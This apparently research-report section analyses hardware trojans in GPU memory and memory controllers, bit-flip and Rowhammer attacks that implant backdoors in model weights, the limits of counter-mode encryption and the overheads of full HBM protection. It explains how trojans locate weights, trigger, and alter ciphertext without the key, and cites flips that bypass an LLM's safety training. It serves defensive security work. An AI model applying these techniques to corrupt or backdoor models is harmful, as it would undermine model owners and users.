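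Researchers would need to test for Rowhammer on GPUs with HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4 from all three makers, adapting their access patterns to each built-in defence, rather than try a few patterns on one card. Counting errors before the memory corrects them would also show whether the cells resist bit flips or the error correction hides them.

Suppliers are the hardest case. Laboratories could open random stacks and compare the base dies with the approved designs, but manufacturers would have to share those designs, and a clean sample would not prove that all the other stacks matched them. Encrypting and authenticating data before it leaves the compute die would reduce the need for these inspections, because the owner would no longer have to trust the memory to keep the weights secret or return them unchanged.

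## Whether encrypted memory stops a trojan that targets weights

If the compute die encrypts everything it sends to memory, a malicious circuit in a memory chip can read only ciphertext, so it can't copy a usable model. But an attacker may want to corrupt the model instead. A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, which detects a chosen condition, and a payload, which does the damage. A trojan that targets weights has to locate them, detect the right moment to act, change them in a way that serves the attacker, and go unnoticed. Encryption blocks some of these steps but barely affects others.

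### The trojan in the memory controller

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues designed a small circuit to hide in the memory controller, which handles every read and write between an accelerator and its DRAM. Chip companies often buy controller designs from other firms to save time, and a dishonest supplier could add the circuit without knowing anything about the model or the software that will run it. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (2020), Hu, Zhao and colleagues added a payload that forces the model to give an answer the attacker chooses. Both papers deal with image classifiers.

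The circuit first has to find the input image, which made up less than 1% of the data read from memory in the later paper's simulations. It treats a burst of writes as the end of a layer and divides the number of reads in each layer by the number of writes. A large drop in this ratio from one layer to the next means that the chip is reading a new image. For example, suppose a classifier's last layer reads 4 million values and writes 1,000, a ratio of 4,000. If the next inference begins with a layer that reads 200,000 values and writes 400,000, the ratio falls to 0.5, a drop by a factor of 8,000. Hu and colleagues set the threshold at a factor of 2,000, while the factor for most other pairs of layers was at most 2.

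The attacker activates the trojan by showing the system a fractal such as the Sierpinski carpet, which repeats one shape at many scales. Each memory request carries 64 bytes, or an 8 × 8 piece of the image. The trojan circuit turns every pixel black or white and chooses a reference piece with a preset share of black pixels. It compares this piece with others that have a similar share, and counts a match if more than 57 of the 64 pixels agree. Enough matches set off the payload. The trigger worked 91% of the time even after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring. In a test on 1.28 million ordinary photographs, it fired wrongly on 0.02% with one reference piece and on none with two.

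The payload in the 2019 design sets random activations to zero as the chip writes them to memory. Zeroing 30% of the values in the convolution layers cut the accuracy of a ResNet by 95%. The newer payload replaces part of the incoming image with a 16 × 16 patch and blanks out the surrounding pixels. The patch is designed in advance to make classifiers give a chosen label. This attack produced the chosen label more than 80% of the time on the four networks used to design the patches, and more than 60% of the time on four others. Without the blanking, it succeeded less than 2% of the time.

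The larger version of the trojan would take up 0.24% of a memory controller's area. Both teams emulated the payloads in software and estimated the area from a circuit design, without building a chip.

As Hu and colleagues point out, the weights are read-only and neither payload changes them. But a circuit in the same position could alter weights as they pass through, and other research has shown which changes would be useful to an attacker.

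### From images to weights

*TrappeD* (2020) moved the trojan into the DRAM chip. The attacker is a dishonest manufacturer who alters the chip's layout file, and the trojan's payloads leak data or cause errors.

Researchers have meanwhile worked out which weight bits to flip in an attack. *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search* (2019) introduced a way to find the few bits that do the most damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) instead flipped chosen bits so that the network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Tossing in the Dark* (2024), extended such attacks to cases where the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model.

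Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, attacked networks trained to resist adversarial images. In simulation, flipping 30 of the 493,648 weight bits in a small classifier reduced this resistance by 59.9%, with a negligible loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *LM-Fix* (2025), which proposes a way to detect bit flips in language models, cites an attack that gets past a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips.

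Many of these attacks rely on Rowhammer, which *ROBBIN* (2026) also uses to plant backdoors during inference. Rowhammer can flip bits only in weak cells, so the attacker has to find a weak cell that holds a useful bit. A trojan in the memory could change any bit that passes through it.

### Finding encrypted weights

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses, so Zhao and colleagues' counting method works just as well on ciphertext. They name oblivious RAM as a defence but consider it impractical for accelerators because of the extra traffic.

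Weights are even easier to find than images because the chip reads them repeatedly during inference but never writes them. A trojan could keep a one-bit flag for each 2 MB region of memory, clear all the flags once the model has loaded, and set a region's flag whenever the chip writes to it. After a few inferences, any region that the chip keeps reading but hasn't written to almost certainly holds weights. A 14 GB model would need about 7,000 flags, which fit in less than 1 KB.

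To plant a backdoor, the attacker must also know which weight lies at which address. If the compiler always places a model the same way, the attacker can learn the layout by compiling a copy. Shuffling the layout prevents this, and encryption stops a trojan from searching for the weights by their values. Without encryption, a trojan could compare passing data with four two-byte weights from a public model, which form a 64-bit pattern that is unlikely to occur elsewhere. For a fine-tuned model, it could compare only the leading bits of a longer run of weights.

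### Recognising the moment

Encryption defeats the fractal trigger because encrypted pixels look random, and two random 8 × 8 pieces agree on more than 57 pixels only about once in 220 billion comparisons. Encryption also defeats triggers that depend on a specific value in memory. *TrappeD* describes an earlier trojan for on-chip memory that fired when certain data reached a preselected address. With encryption, the attacker can still write to that address but can't choose which bits are stored there.

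Triggers that don't depend on the data still work when memory is encrypted. A trojan could count inferences, or wait for many accesses to a single address, a method that Lee and colleagues list in their survey. An attacker who can send requests to the model could also activate the trojan through the timing of those requests, for example with a set pattern of long and short pauses.

Deterministic encryption, the weakness behind TEE.fail, could also let an attacker trigger the trojan by sending the same image five times in a row. The trojan could activate when it detects the repeated ciphertext. Counter mode prevents the ciphertext from repeating.

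A backdoor in the weights makes the hardware trigger less important. The network computes on decrypted data, so it can recognise a pattern in an image or a prompt that a circuit in the memory can't detect. The trojan only has to change the right weights at some point before the attacker uses the backdoor. Encryption that hides the trigger from a trojan is therefore of limited use unless it also prevents precise changes to the weights. *HAMLOCK* (2025) combines altered weights with small trojan circuits, which can sit in the memory access path or elsewhere on the chip.

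### Changing a weight without the key

Counter mode on its own does not prevent them. Suppose the accelerator stores an 8-bit weight of 5, and the matching byte of the pad is 10110010:

| Step | Bits | Value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 00000101 | 5 |
| Stored ciphertext (weight ⊕ pad) | 10110111 | – |
| Ciphertext after the trojan flips the top bit | 00110111 | – |
| Decrypted weight (altered ciphertext ⊕ pad) | 10000101 | −123 |

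The trojan doesn't need the key, the pad or the weight's original value. In the usual format for signed 8-bit numbers, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it always raises or lowers the weight by 128.

An attacker who knows the original weight can choose the new value exactly. To turn 5 into 100, the trojan XORs the stored byte with 5 ⊕ 100, which is 01100001. If the accelerator runs a public model, the attacker knows every weight and could write a complete backdoor into the model despite the encryption.

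A list of 30 bit flips would fit in about 140 bytes, since identifying one bit among 14 GB takes 37 bits. Getting the list into the trojan is harder, because the manufacturer builds the memory long before anyone decides which model will run on it. Encryption rules out the simplest way to send the list later, storing it in memory as ordinary data for the trojan to read, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need a list.

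#### Scrambling a block

If the data itself passes through AES, one flipped bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block in a way the attacker can't control, so planting a backdoor is impractical.

The damage from a scrambled block depends on the number format. An 8-bit weight must be between −128 and 127, and most networks tolerate a few random weights in that range. Weights in half precision, a common two-byte format for fractions, can become far larger. If the eight weights in a block become random bits, there is a 93% chance that at least one has a size of 256 or more, or isn't a valid number. Most weights are smaller than 1, so a single scrambled block could ruin a layer's output.

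#### Adding a tag

A MAC stops both kinds of change. Hua and colleagues use 64-bit tags in MgX, so altered data has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of passing the check, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. If the chip stops at the first failure, the trojan gets only one attempt. Even if the chip kept going, a trojan trying a billion different tags a second would take almost 300 years on average to hit the right one.

Checks with less overhead offer much less protection. Lee and colleagues describe schemes that use the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, which shows whether the number of ones in the other bits is odd or even. An attacker can defeat this by flipping two bits, so one proposal encrypts the weights and parity bits together. That doesn't work in counter mode, where flipping the top bit and the parity bit of the ciphertext still gives a weight that passes. If the cipher scrambles the whole block,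 each of sixteen 8-bit weights has a one-in-two chance of passing, and all of them pass once in 65,536 attempts on average. This catches random faults well enough, but a patient attacker would eventually get through.

The page table needs its own tag, in addition to those on the weights. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) flips bits in the page table rather than in the weights, so that the processor fetches the wrong block. A tag tied to the physical address doesn't reveal the substitution, because the substitute block does belong at the address that the processor reads.

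#### Readable weights as targets

Selective encryption leaves many weights that an attacker can change directly. SEAL encrypts the rows with the largest weights because the small ones are of little use to a thief, but an attacker can make a small weight large. In half precision, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 655. A ranking meant to prevent theft is therefore a poor guide to which weights an attacker could use to do damage.

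Shuffling the weights doesn't prevent tampering either, as Lee and colleagues note. It makes a precise change harder, but an attacker who wants to wreck the model can enlarge almost any weight.

### When old data is useful

Replaying old weights helps an attacker only if the owner updates or trains the model. A hidden circuit has no room to store an old copy of a 14 GB model, but it can drop the new writes so that the old data stays in place, as DDRop did on real servers.

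Suppose a company finds a weakness in its model, retrains it, and loads the repaired version over the old one under the same key. The trojan drops the writes to three layers. The old blocks still match their old tags, so unless something checks freshness, the accelerator accepts them and runs a mixture of old and new layers. Retraining often changes weights only slightly, so the mixture might work almost normally but lack part of the repair.

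MgX would catch a trojan that replays an old model's weights, because loading the new model raises its weight counter and the old tags no longer match. Changing the memory key for every model would also work. Without tags, the old blocks decrypt to noise if the compute die generates the version numbers. If the version numbers are stored in DRAM, the trojan can save them with the old blocks and replay both, and everything decrypts correctly.

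An attacker has many more chances during training because every step rewrites the weights. Lee and colleagues note that training can often recover from corrupted bits, so an occasional flip may do little harm. Dropping every update to one layer could do more harm, because that layer would never learn and the others would have to adapt to it. After an expensive training run, the owner might notice only that the model performs poorly and blame the data.

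### Avoiding notice

A bit flipped by Rowhammer stays flipped until something rewrites it, so an owner can find it by comparing the stored weights with the original file. A trojan can instead alter the weights as they leave memory and keep the stored copy intact, so reloading the model wouldn't help. It could corrupt a single request and return the correct weights to any program that later checks them.

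Error correction doesn't help if the trojan handles both the data and the check bits, because it can compute new check bits that match the altered data. Factory tests may also miss the trojan, since the *TrappeD* circuits were designed to pass them.

A MAC detects the first block the trojan alters, whatever triggered the change, but only if the check covers every read. Securator's check of repeated reads has a gap, which a trojan could exploit by altering only the later reads.

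### Getting a stolen copy out

A memory chip has no network connection, so a trojan in it that copies weights needs another way to send them out. If the GPU's HBM is unencrypted, the host might be able to collect them. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the host can still read the open region of the HBM. The GPU's firewall checks which address the host requests, but it can't check whether the memory returns the data stored at that address. If a trojan in the HBM answered a read of the open region with bytes from the protected region, the host would receive readable weights. No one has demonstrated this attack, but the published description of the mode includes nothing that would prevent it. If the GPU encrypted its HBM, the host would receive only ciphertext.

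The table shows what a trojan in a DRAM chip, or in the base die of an HBM stack, could do against each defence:

| Defence | Copy the weights | Find the weights | Make a precise change | Bring back old data | Withhold data or force errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full encryption with a MAC and freshness | Ciphertext only | Possible | Detected | Detected | Possible |
| Encryption alone | Ciphertext only | Possible | Possible in counter mode; impractical if the cipher scrambles whole blocks | Possible, unless version numbers generated on the die turn it into noise | Possible |
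| Selective encryption | The readable share | Possible | Possible on readable weights | Possible for readable weights | Possible |
| Shuffled layout | All, in the wrong order | Possible, but individual weights are harder to find | Possible, but harder to aim | Possible | Possible |
| Unencrypted HBM | All | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Stopping the accelerator

No defence in the table can make a malicious memory return the right data. A DRAM chip has to respond after a fixed number of clock cycles, so a trojan there would withhold the right data by returning other data on time. A trojan in the memory controller could also delay the response.

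With integrity checks, the accelerator stops when a trojan forces an error, instead of producing wrong results. Stopping is usually safer, but it may be what the attacker wants. If an accelerator locked its memory after a single mismatch, as SGX did, a trojan could keep it out of service by flipping one bit after every restart. Lee and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can cause harm if it fails to make a decision in time.

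Thousands of machines may use the same memory. A trojan could keep time by counting the refresh commands that DRAM receives at regular intervals, so machines that started together could all fail at the same time. The owner would see a series of failed checks but couldn't easily tell an attack from a bad batch of memory.

An accelerator can recover from some failures by reading the block again or reloading it from storage. A few retries are safe, because each gives the trojan only another 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of passing the tag check. Retries help with temporary faults but not with a trojan that corrupts every read. The owner would then have to move the work to another machine, preferably one with memory from a different supplier. Tags that cover small blocks make this decision easier because they show whether all the failures come from one memory chip or stack.

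### Which side of the encryption engine

The table applies only if data passes through the encryption engine before it reaches the trojan. That holds for a trojan in a DRAM chip or an HBM base die, but not necessarily for one in the memory controller, where Zhao and colleagues put theirs. If the engine sits between the on-chip buffers and the controller, the controller handles only ciphertext and the fractal trigger fails. SEAL puts an AES engine inside each memory controller, so part of the controller handles unencrypted data.

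A trojan on the readable side of the engine defeats even full protection. It can alter outgoing data before the chip encrypts it and computes the tag, so the tag will be valid for the altered data. It can also alter incoming weights after they have passed the check. If a company buys a memory controller with built-in encryption, the supplier of that defence could also insert such a trojan or a way to leak the key. Trojans elsewhere on the compute die also defeat full protection, including the *HAMLOCK* circuits in the arithmetic units or at the final output.

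Chips that compute inside their memory can't keep the weights encrypted during computation, because the memory cells themselves do the multiplication. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes a trojan for one such design. The trojan switches off the output converters of selected neurons and uses brief changes in the chip's power consumption to recover more than 90% of the weights.

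## What full memory protection would cost for large language models

The main objection to encrypting a GPU's HBM and checking everything the GPU reads from it is that this would be slow. Jain and colleagues write that encryption "would impose prohibitive overhead on every memory access", but give no measurement. The overhead would come partly from tags and version numbers, which use memory bandwidth, and partly from encryption engines, which use area and power on the compute die.

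### Reading every weight for every token

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read nearly all the model's weights from HBM. If it serves a single request (a batch size of one), it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per read.

A GPU takes far longer to read a weight from memory than to do the arithmetic for using it once. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 1,574 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's B300. The cloud vendor Spheron lists that GPU's memory bandwidth as 8 TB per second, so the B300 can do almost 200 operations for every byte it reads. A two-byte weight used once needs only two operations, or one per byte. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and every extra byte read would delay the next token.

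Consider a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each on an H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 TB per second:

| Protection | Extra data | Data read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.0 GB | 20.9 ms |
| Encryption without counters or tags | 0% | 70.0 GB | 20.9 ms |
| Version numbers computed on the die, one tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 71.1 GB | 21.2 ms |
| Version numbers computed on the die, one tag per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 78.8 GB | 23.5 ms |
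| Version number and tag stored for every 64 bytes | 23.4% | 86.4 GB | 25.8 ms |

The second row shows how Intel protects server memory under TDX. Yang, Sonji and Jog explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that TDX uses AES-XTS, which runs AES without stored counters. AES-XTS adds no memory traffic, but its encryption is deterministic, which TEE.fail exploited, and it does not provide freshness.

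These times assume the memory runs at full speed and leave out the KV cache. The last row also leaves out the integrity tree, and its 86.4 GB does not fit in the H100's 80 GB of memory. Faster memory shortens all the times but leaves the percentages unchanged. At the 22 TB per second that CRN Asia reports for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the same model would take 3.2 ms per token without protection and 3.9 ms with the scheme in the last row.

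Servers usually process many requests together, so one reading of the weights produces a token for each request. On the B300, with two-byte weights, the arithmetic for about 200 requests would take as long as reading the weights. With more requests, the arithmetic would take longer than the reading, so the accelerator could fetch tags without delaying anything.

But each request has its own KV cache. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for every token, each token adds 328 KB to the cache, and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 2.6 GB. Thirty-two such conversations need 84 GB, more than the weights in the example, and the GPU reads all of it for each new set of tokens. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a comparison of NVIDIA's specifications, lists text generation with a large KV cache among the workloads that benefit from faster memory. Long conversations can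 therefore keep the memory busy no matter how many requests share the weights.

Extra memory traffic matters less during prefill, when the GPU reads the user's prompt, than when it generates the response. In prefill, the GPU processes many of the prompt's tokens together and reuses each weight it loads across them.

### How many encryption engines a GPU would need

The times in the table hold only if the encryption engines keep up with the memory. A pipelined AES engine that produces 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz handles 24 GB per second. The number needed depends on the GPU's bandwidth:

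| GPU | Memory bandwidth | AES pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.79 TB/s | 75 |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 140 |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 920 |

The bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000 comes from Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*. A real chip would need somewhat more engines than calculated here because each memory channel needs a whole number of them. An H100 with 80 memory channels receives about 42 GB per second on each, so it would need two pipelines per channel, or 160 in total. Having too few engines would slow the chip more than the tags would. With 70 pipelines, the H100 in the example would take 42 ms per token, twice as long as without encryption.

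Each pipeline also delays the data slightly. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021) reports that the delay has a limited effect because a GPU runs so many threads that it can work on some while others wait. The study identifies the integrity tree as the harder problem.

Published figures for the area of an encryption engine lead to very different estimates for an H100. With SEAL's figures of 8 GB per second and 1 mm² per engine, an H100 would need about 420 mm² of engines, half of its 814 mm² die. SecureLoop's estimate for the Eyeriss chip works out to 139,000 gates per engine, including the tag circuits. Putting 160 of these engines on an H100 would take 22 million gates, or roughly 90 million transistors at about four per gate. That is 0.1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

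The gate count is probably the better guide, because an engine's area depends heavily on how small the manufacturer can make its transistors. The estimate based on it could still be too low, since wiring takes up space and Eyeriss is a low-power chip that doesn't need engines running at 1.5 GHz. Even if the figure were ten times higher, the engines would use only about 1% of the H100's transistors.

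Power is a bigger concern. In the GuardNN study, encrypting 34 GB per second added 1.8% to the power of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. If that means 1.8% of the chip's rated maximum of 75 W, encrypting data at an H100's full memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second would take 133 W, almost a fifth of the H100's 700 W. Encryption engines on an H100 should use considerably less, because Google's chip was made with much older manufacturing technology. But a Rubin GPU would have to encrypt 6.6 times as much data per second as an H100, and none of these estimates covers the manufacturing technology of either GPU.

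NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its DRAM, is some practical evidence that a commercial GPU can fit encryption engines that handle more than half of an H100's memory bandwidth.

### Version numbers on a programmable GPU

The GPU can keep the extra traffic at 1.6% only if it computes its version numbers on the die, but it lacks the fixed schedule that MgX relies on. Still, a server that runs a language model does much the same work for every token, and it is easy to assign version numbers to most of its memory traffic.

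The weights need only one version number, as in MgX. This is also true of mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their layers into separate networks called experts and use a router to choose a few of these for each token. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, uses 6 billion of its 229 billion weights per token. The GPU's reads are therefore unpredictable, but reads don't change a version number. The addresses do reveal more than in a model without experts, because the choice of experts depends on the user's text.

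#### Reused pages in the KV cache

Version numbers are harder to assign to the KV cache because the GPU keeps writing to it. Serving software such as vLLM divides the cache into pages that hold a fixed number of tokens and gives each free page to whichever request needs one next. A compiler can't predict the order of these assignments, but the serving software makes them and could number each one.

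Suppose page 7 goes to one user as assignment 1,001 and later to another as assignment 1,002. The GPU uses these assignment numbers as version numbers. If an attacker restores the first user's data, the tag check fails because the old tag depends on 1,001, not 1,002.

This works as long as the GPU writes each token's slot only once per assignment. Many servers write some slots twice because they use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. When the large model rejects a guess, the server overwrites that token's keys and values, and the second write would reuse the pad from the first. Giving each write to a slot its own version number would prevent this. With the 80-layer model above, 64 GB of KV cache holds about 195,000 tokens. At 8 bytes each, their current version numbers would take up 1.6 MB, a small part of the 50 MB cache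 on an H100's compute die.

The amount of data each tag covers also has to match the size of the GPU's writes. In the example, the 2,048 numbers per layer might be split into 16 vectors of 128 numbers, which the software stores in different places. Each vector takes up 256 bytes, so a tag for 512 bytes would cover vectors from two tokens. Each time the GPU wrote the second vector, it would have to read back the first to compute the new tag. Blocks of 256 bytes avoid this but raise the extra traffic from 1.6% to 3.1%.

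#### Writes the schedule doesn't show

GPU caches create a deeper problem for MgX. Hua and colleagues designed it for accelerators that explicitly move data between on-chip memory and DRAM, so each write in the schedule is one write to DRAM. A GPU program writes to a cache, which writes the data to DRAM only when it has to make room, so the program's writes don't match DRAM writes one for one.

Suppose a GPU program, called a kernel, adds three values to a running total. Depending on what else is in the cache, the GPU may write only the final total to DRAM, or it may also write one or both of the earlier totals. If the schedule gives all these writes the same version number, the chip encrypts different totals with the same pad.

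This doesn't affect the weights during inference, because the GPU never changes them. KV-cache writes could also be safe if the kernel always filled a whole block before the cache could send it to DRAM. For arbitrary kernels, the GPU needs hardware that counts the writes that reach DRAM.

### Counting the writes that reach DRAM

In *Common Counters*, Na, Lee and colleagues propose such hardware for GPUs with GDDR memory outside the package. They first simulated a 28-core GPU with an earlier design that packs many counters into each cache line. Memory-intensive benchmarks lost 45 to 78% of their performance. The slowdown came mainly from fetching counters. Removing the tag traffic helped little, but the worst-affected benchmark ran more than twice as fast when the researchers assumed that every counter was already on the die.

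They then looked at how often GPU programs write to each part of memory. In many regions, every part received the same number of writes, often just the initial copy from the host. In seven larger applications, including two image classifiers, an average of 60% of 32 KB regions followed this pattern.

Common Counters uses this regularity to avoid most counter reads. It divides memory into 128 KB segments and keeps a list of up to 15 counter values on the die. After each transfer from the host and each kernel, the GPU scans the counters in the regions that changed. If all the counters in a segment are equal, it stores a 4-bit pointer to the matching value in the list. Later reads from that segment take the counter from the list. When a kernel writes to the segment, the GPU cancels the pointer until the next scan.

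The full set of counters and the integrity tree remain in DRAM, and the GPU updates them as usual. Unlike in MgX, security therefore doesn't depend on a compiler predicting the writes.

The 70 GB model would have about 534,000 segments, and their pointers would take up 267 KB. SGX-style version numbers for the same weights would take up 7.7 GB. The method would probably suit a KV cache less well. After hours of use, some pages would have had hundreds more writes than others, and 15 common values would not cover them all, so the GPU would have to fetch many of the ordinary counters.

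In simulation, Common Counters slowed GPU programs by an average of 2.9%, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier design. Both figures assume that the tags are stored in memory chips meant for error correction and travel with the data, so they take no extra bandwidth. On a GPU without this spare capacity, the tags would add to the slowdown. The benchmarks didn't include a language model.

*Plutus*, another proposal for GPUs, reports that counters and tags require more than 200% extra bandwidth for some irregular access patterns. That figure is a poor guide to text generation, because the GPU reads most of its data sequentially. Plutus reduces tag traffic by exploiting values that recur in memory, but the weights of a trained model may repeat less than ordinary program data.

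### What the confidential-computing benchmarks measure

Simulations of this kind cannot replace a test on a real GPU running a large model. Many such tests of NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode exist, but those on the H100, B200 and B300 provide almost no evidence about memory encryption, because they compare the mode on and off, and the HBM is most likely unencrypted either way.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduced HBM encryption. Its researchers could not test a B100 because no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode. Yin and Wang, who tested the later B300, say a firewall protects its memory, not encryption.

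Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), an early test of the older Hopper generation, reports that confidential mode reduced performance by less than 5% for most typical language-model queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Results on newer GPUs vary more. The table shows how much throughput several models lost when confidential mode was on. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

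| Test | GPUs | Model | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8B | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72B | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 | 1.5% |
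| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Yin and Wang, default settings | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6, 27B | 128 | 21% |
| NVIDIA, patched software | B300, number not given | Qwen3.5, 397B | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA describes its results as "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to those without confidential computing. Across its 14 test settings, the average was about 96% and the worst 92.5%. NVIDIA doesn't say how many B300 GPUs it used, but it must have used at least two, because the model's weights take up roughly 400 GB and each GPU has 288 GB of memory.

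Asad and Grunseid's results support a figure of around 98% for well-tuned software, but a customer who installed the standard version of the same serving program could get as little as 61%. Asad, Grunseid, Yin and Wang all work for confidential-computing companies, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once.

#### Where the time goes

For each token, the host sends the GPU commands to launch a series of kernels. In confidential mode it has to encrypt these commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Their program imitating one step of text generation, with about 181 launches, took 6.4 ms in confidential mode and 2.6 ms without it. When they recorded the launches in a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command, the step took 2.59 ms in confidential mode and 2.50 ms without it. The arithmetic was the same with and without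 the graph, so most of the delay came from the commands and not from the GPU's memory.

Asad and Grunseid estimate the overhead by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. That figure is too low for their own test without a graph, where the difference is about 20 microseconds per launch. They do call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured 31 microseconds on a system with eight GPUs.

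Serving software also copies each new token back to the host. Normally the GPU works on the next token during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program. This caused the 34 to 39% loss for Qwen3. Moving the copy to a separate thread let it overlap with the GPU's work again.

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies in the other direction, from the host to the GPU. In one test, 1,138 of these copies took 1.39 ms each instead of 0.03 ms, which accounted for almost the entire slowdown. They found no extra delay from launching kernels one at a time, which contradicts Asad and Grunseid. The two teams used different GPUs and software versions, which may explain the disagreement. In Yin and Wang's main test, one change to the scheduling settings recovered 57% of the lost throughput.

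Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on an H100. Kernels took only 0.48% longer to run, but launching them took 1.42 times as long and copying data took 5.8 times as long. When programs let the GPU fetch data from the host's memory on demand, however, their kernels took 189 times as long on average, so a model that doesn't fit in the GPU's memory could become extremely slow.

Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs, by 11 to 18% on four B200s. The effect is greatest during prefill, when the GPUs exchange large activations. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, throughput fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, but by only about 1 to 4% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

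Memory encryption with tags would have almost the opposite effect, adding little time to prefill and the most to text generation, where the GPU waits for memory. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss with prompts of 32,000 tokens, but the GPU reads a very large KV cache for such prompts, and every tag on it would add traffic. CUDA graphs wouldn't help, because they reduce the number of commands and not the number of bytes. The low losses in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the losses from encrypted HBM.

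### The card with encrypted memory

The RTX PRO 6000 could provide better evidence because its DRAM is encrypted in confidential mode. Yin and Wang also tested this card and report that it lost about 10% of its throughput on a workload where the B300 lost about 26%.

If the card encrypts its memory only in confidential mode, encryption accounted for at most about 10% in that test. The share is probably much smaller, because small copies delay the RTX PRO 6000 too. But if the card always encrypts its DRAM, both measurements include the overhead, and comparing them can't show how large it is. NVIDIA's statement that the traffic is encrypted doesn't specify whether this happens only in confidential mode.

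In Yin and Wang's published memory test, run on the B300, turning on confidential mode cut the measured bandwidth by 9%, from 3.16 to 2.88 TB per second. This drop is hard to interpret because the test used less than half of the B300's memory bandwidth even with the mode off, so something other than the memory must have limited its speed.

### Training

Training stores other data besides the weights. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, called the optimizer state. Each step normally updates every weight and both averages once, so the step number can be their version number, as long as the caches write each result to DRAM only once.

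In a mixture-of-experts model, the program may skip an expert's update if no token reaches that expert during a step, so the expert's data keeps its old version number. The GPU then needs a separate version number for each expert, because decrypting the old data with the latest step number would produce noise.

Protecting the optimizer's memory traffic would add very little time to training. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s, and each step took 14 seconds without confidential computing. If the optimizer reads and writes a total of 28 bytes per weight, each GPU moves about 144 GB per step, which takes 18 ms at 8 TB per second. Storing a version number and a tag for every 64 bytes would add about 4 ms. Activations cause more traffic, and it isn't clear how much of that traffic the GPU could overlap with its arithmetic.

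Confidential mode itself slowed training more than well-tuned inference. The same model took 13% longer per training step, and a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They give a range of 10 to 13% in their summary but leave out a test with 8-bit numbers in which each step took 24% longer.

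Batch size affects overhead in training too. When Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on an H100, confidential mode reduced throughput by an average of 24% with 64 images per batch and 7.3% with 1,024.

Some training systems keep the optimizer state in the host's memory and let the CPU update it. The weights and gradients then move between the CPU and the accelerator at every step. If the two sides number their data differently, they have to decrypt and re-encrypt each tensor as it moves. *TensorTEE* addresses this mismatch in numbering.

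### Measurements that would settle the cost

An RTX PRO 6000 would be enough for a first experiment. A kernel would read DRAM at full speed for several seconds without contacting the host, once with memory encryption on and once with it off. NVIDIA would have to confirm that the setting turns encryption off. If bandwidth stayed the same, the encryption engines would be fast enough. A drop of about 11% would suggest an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes, though tags stored in space reserved for error correction might not cause a drop.

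The same card could then generate text for a single request, with each step recorded in one CUDA graph so that commands from the host have little effect on the results. Repeating this with short and long conversations would show how much the KV cache adds to the overhead. Measuring power as well would fill the largest gap in the published estimates.

GPUs with HBM are harder to test because there is no version with encrypted memory to compare them with. A chip designer could lay out AES and tag circuits for a current manufacturing process and report their area and power at memory bandwidths of 3.35 and 22 TB per second. Researchers could also record the memory traffic of a busy language-model server, including expert routing, rejected draft tokens and reused KV-cache pages, and replay it in a simulator with different ways of storing counters and tags. They would have to record what the GPU's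 cache sends to DRAM, because the software's list of writes would miss repeated writes.

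## What must still be trusted when memory is encrypted

The accelerators described so far have to decrypt weights before they can multiply with them, so their designers all assume that the compute die can be trusted. Encrypting memory means a model's owner no longer has to trust the DRAM to keep the model secret, but the owner still has to trust the die and everyone who makes, stores or checks the keys.

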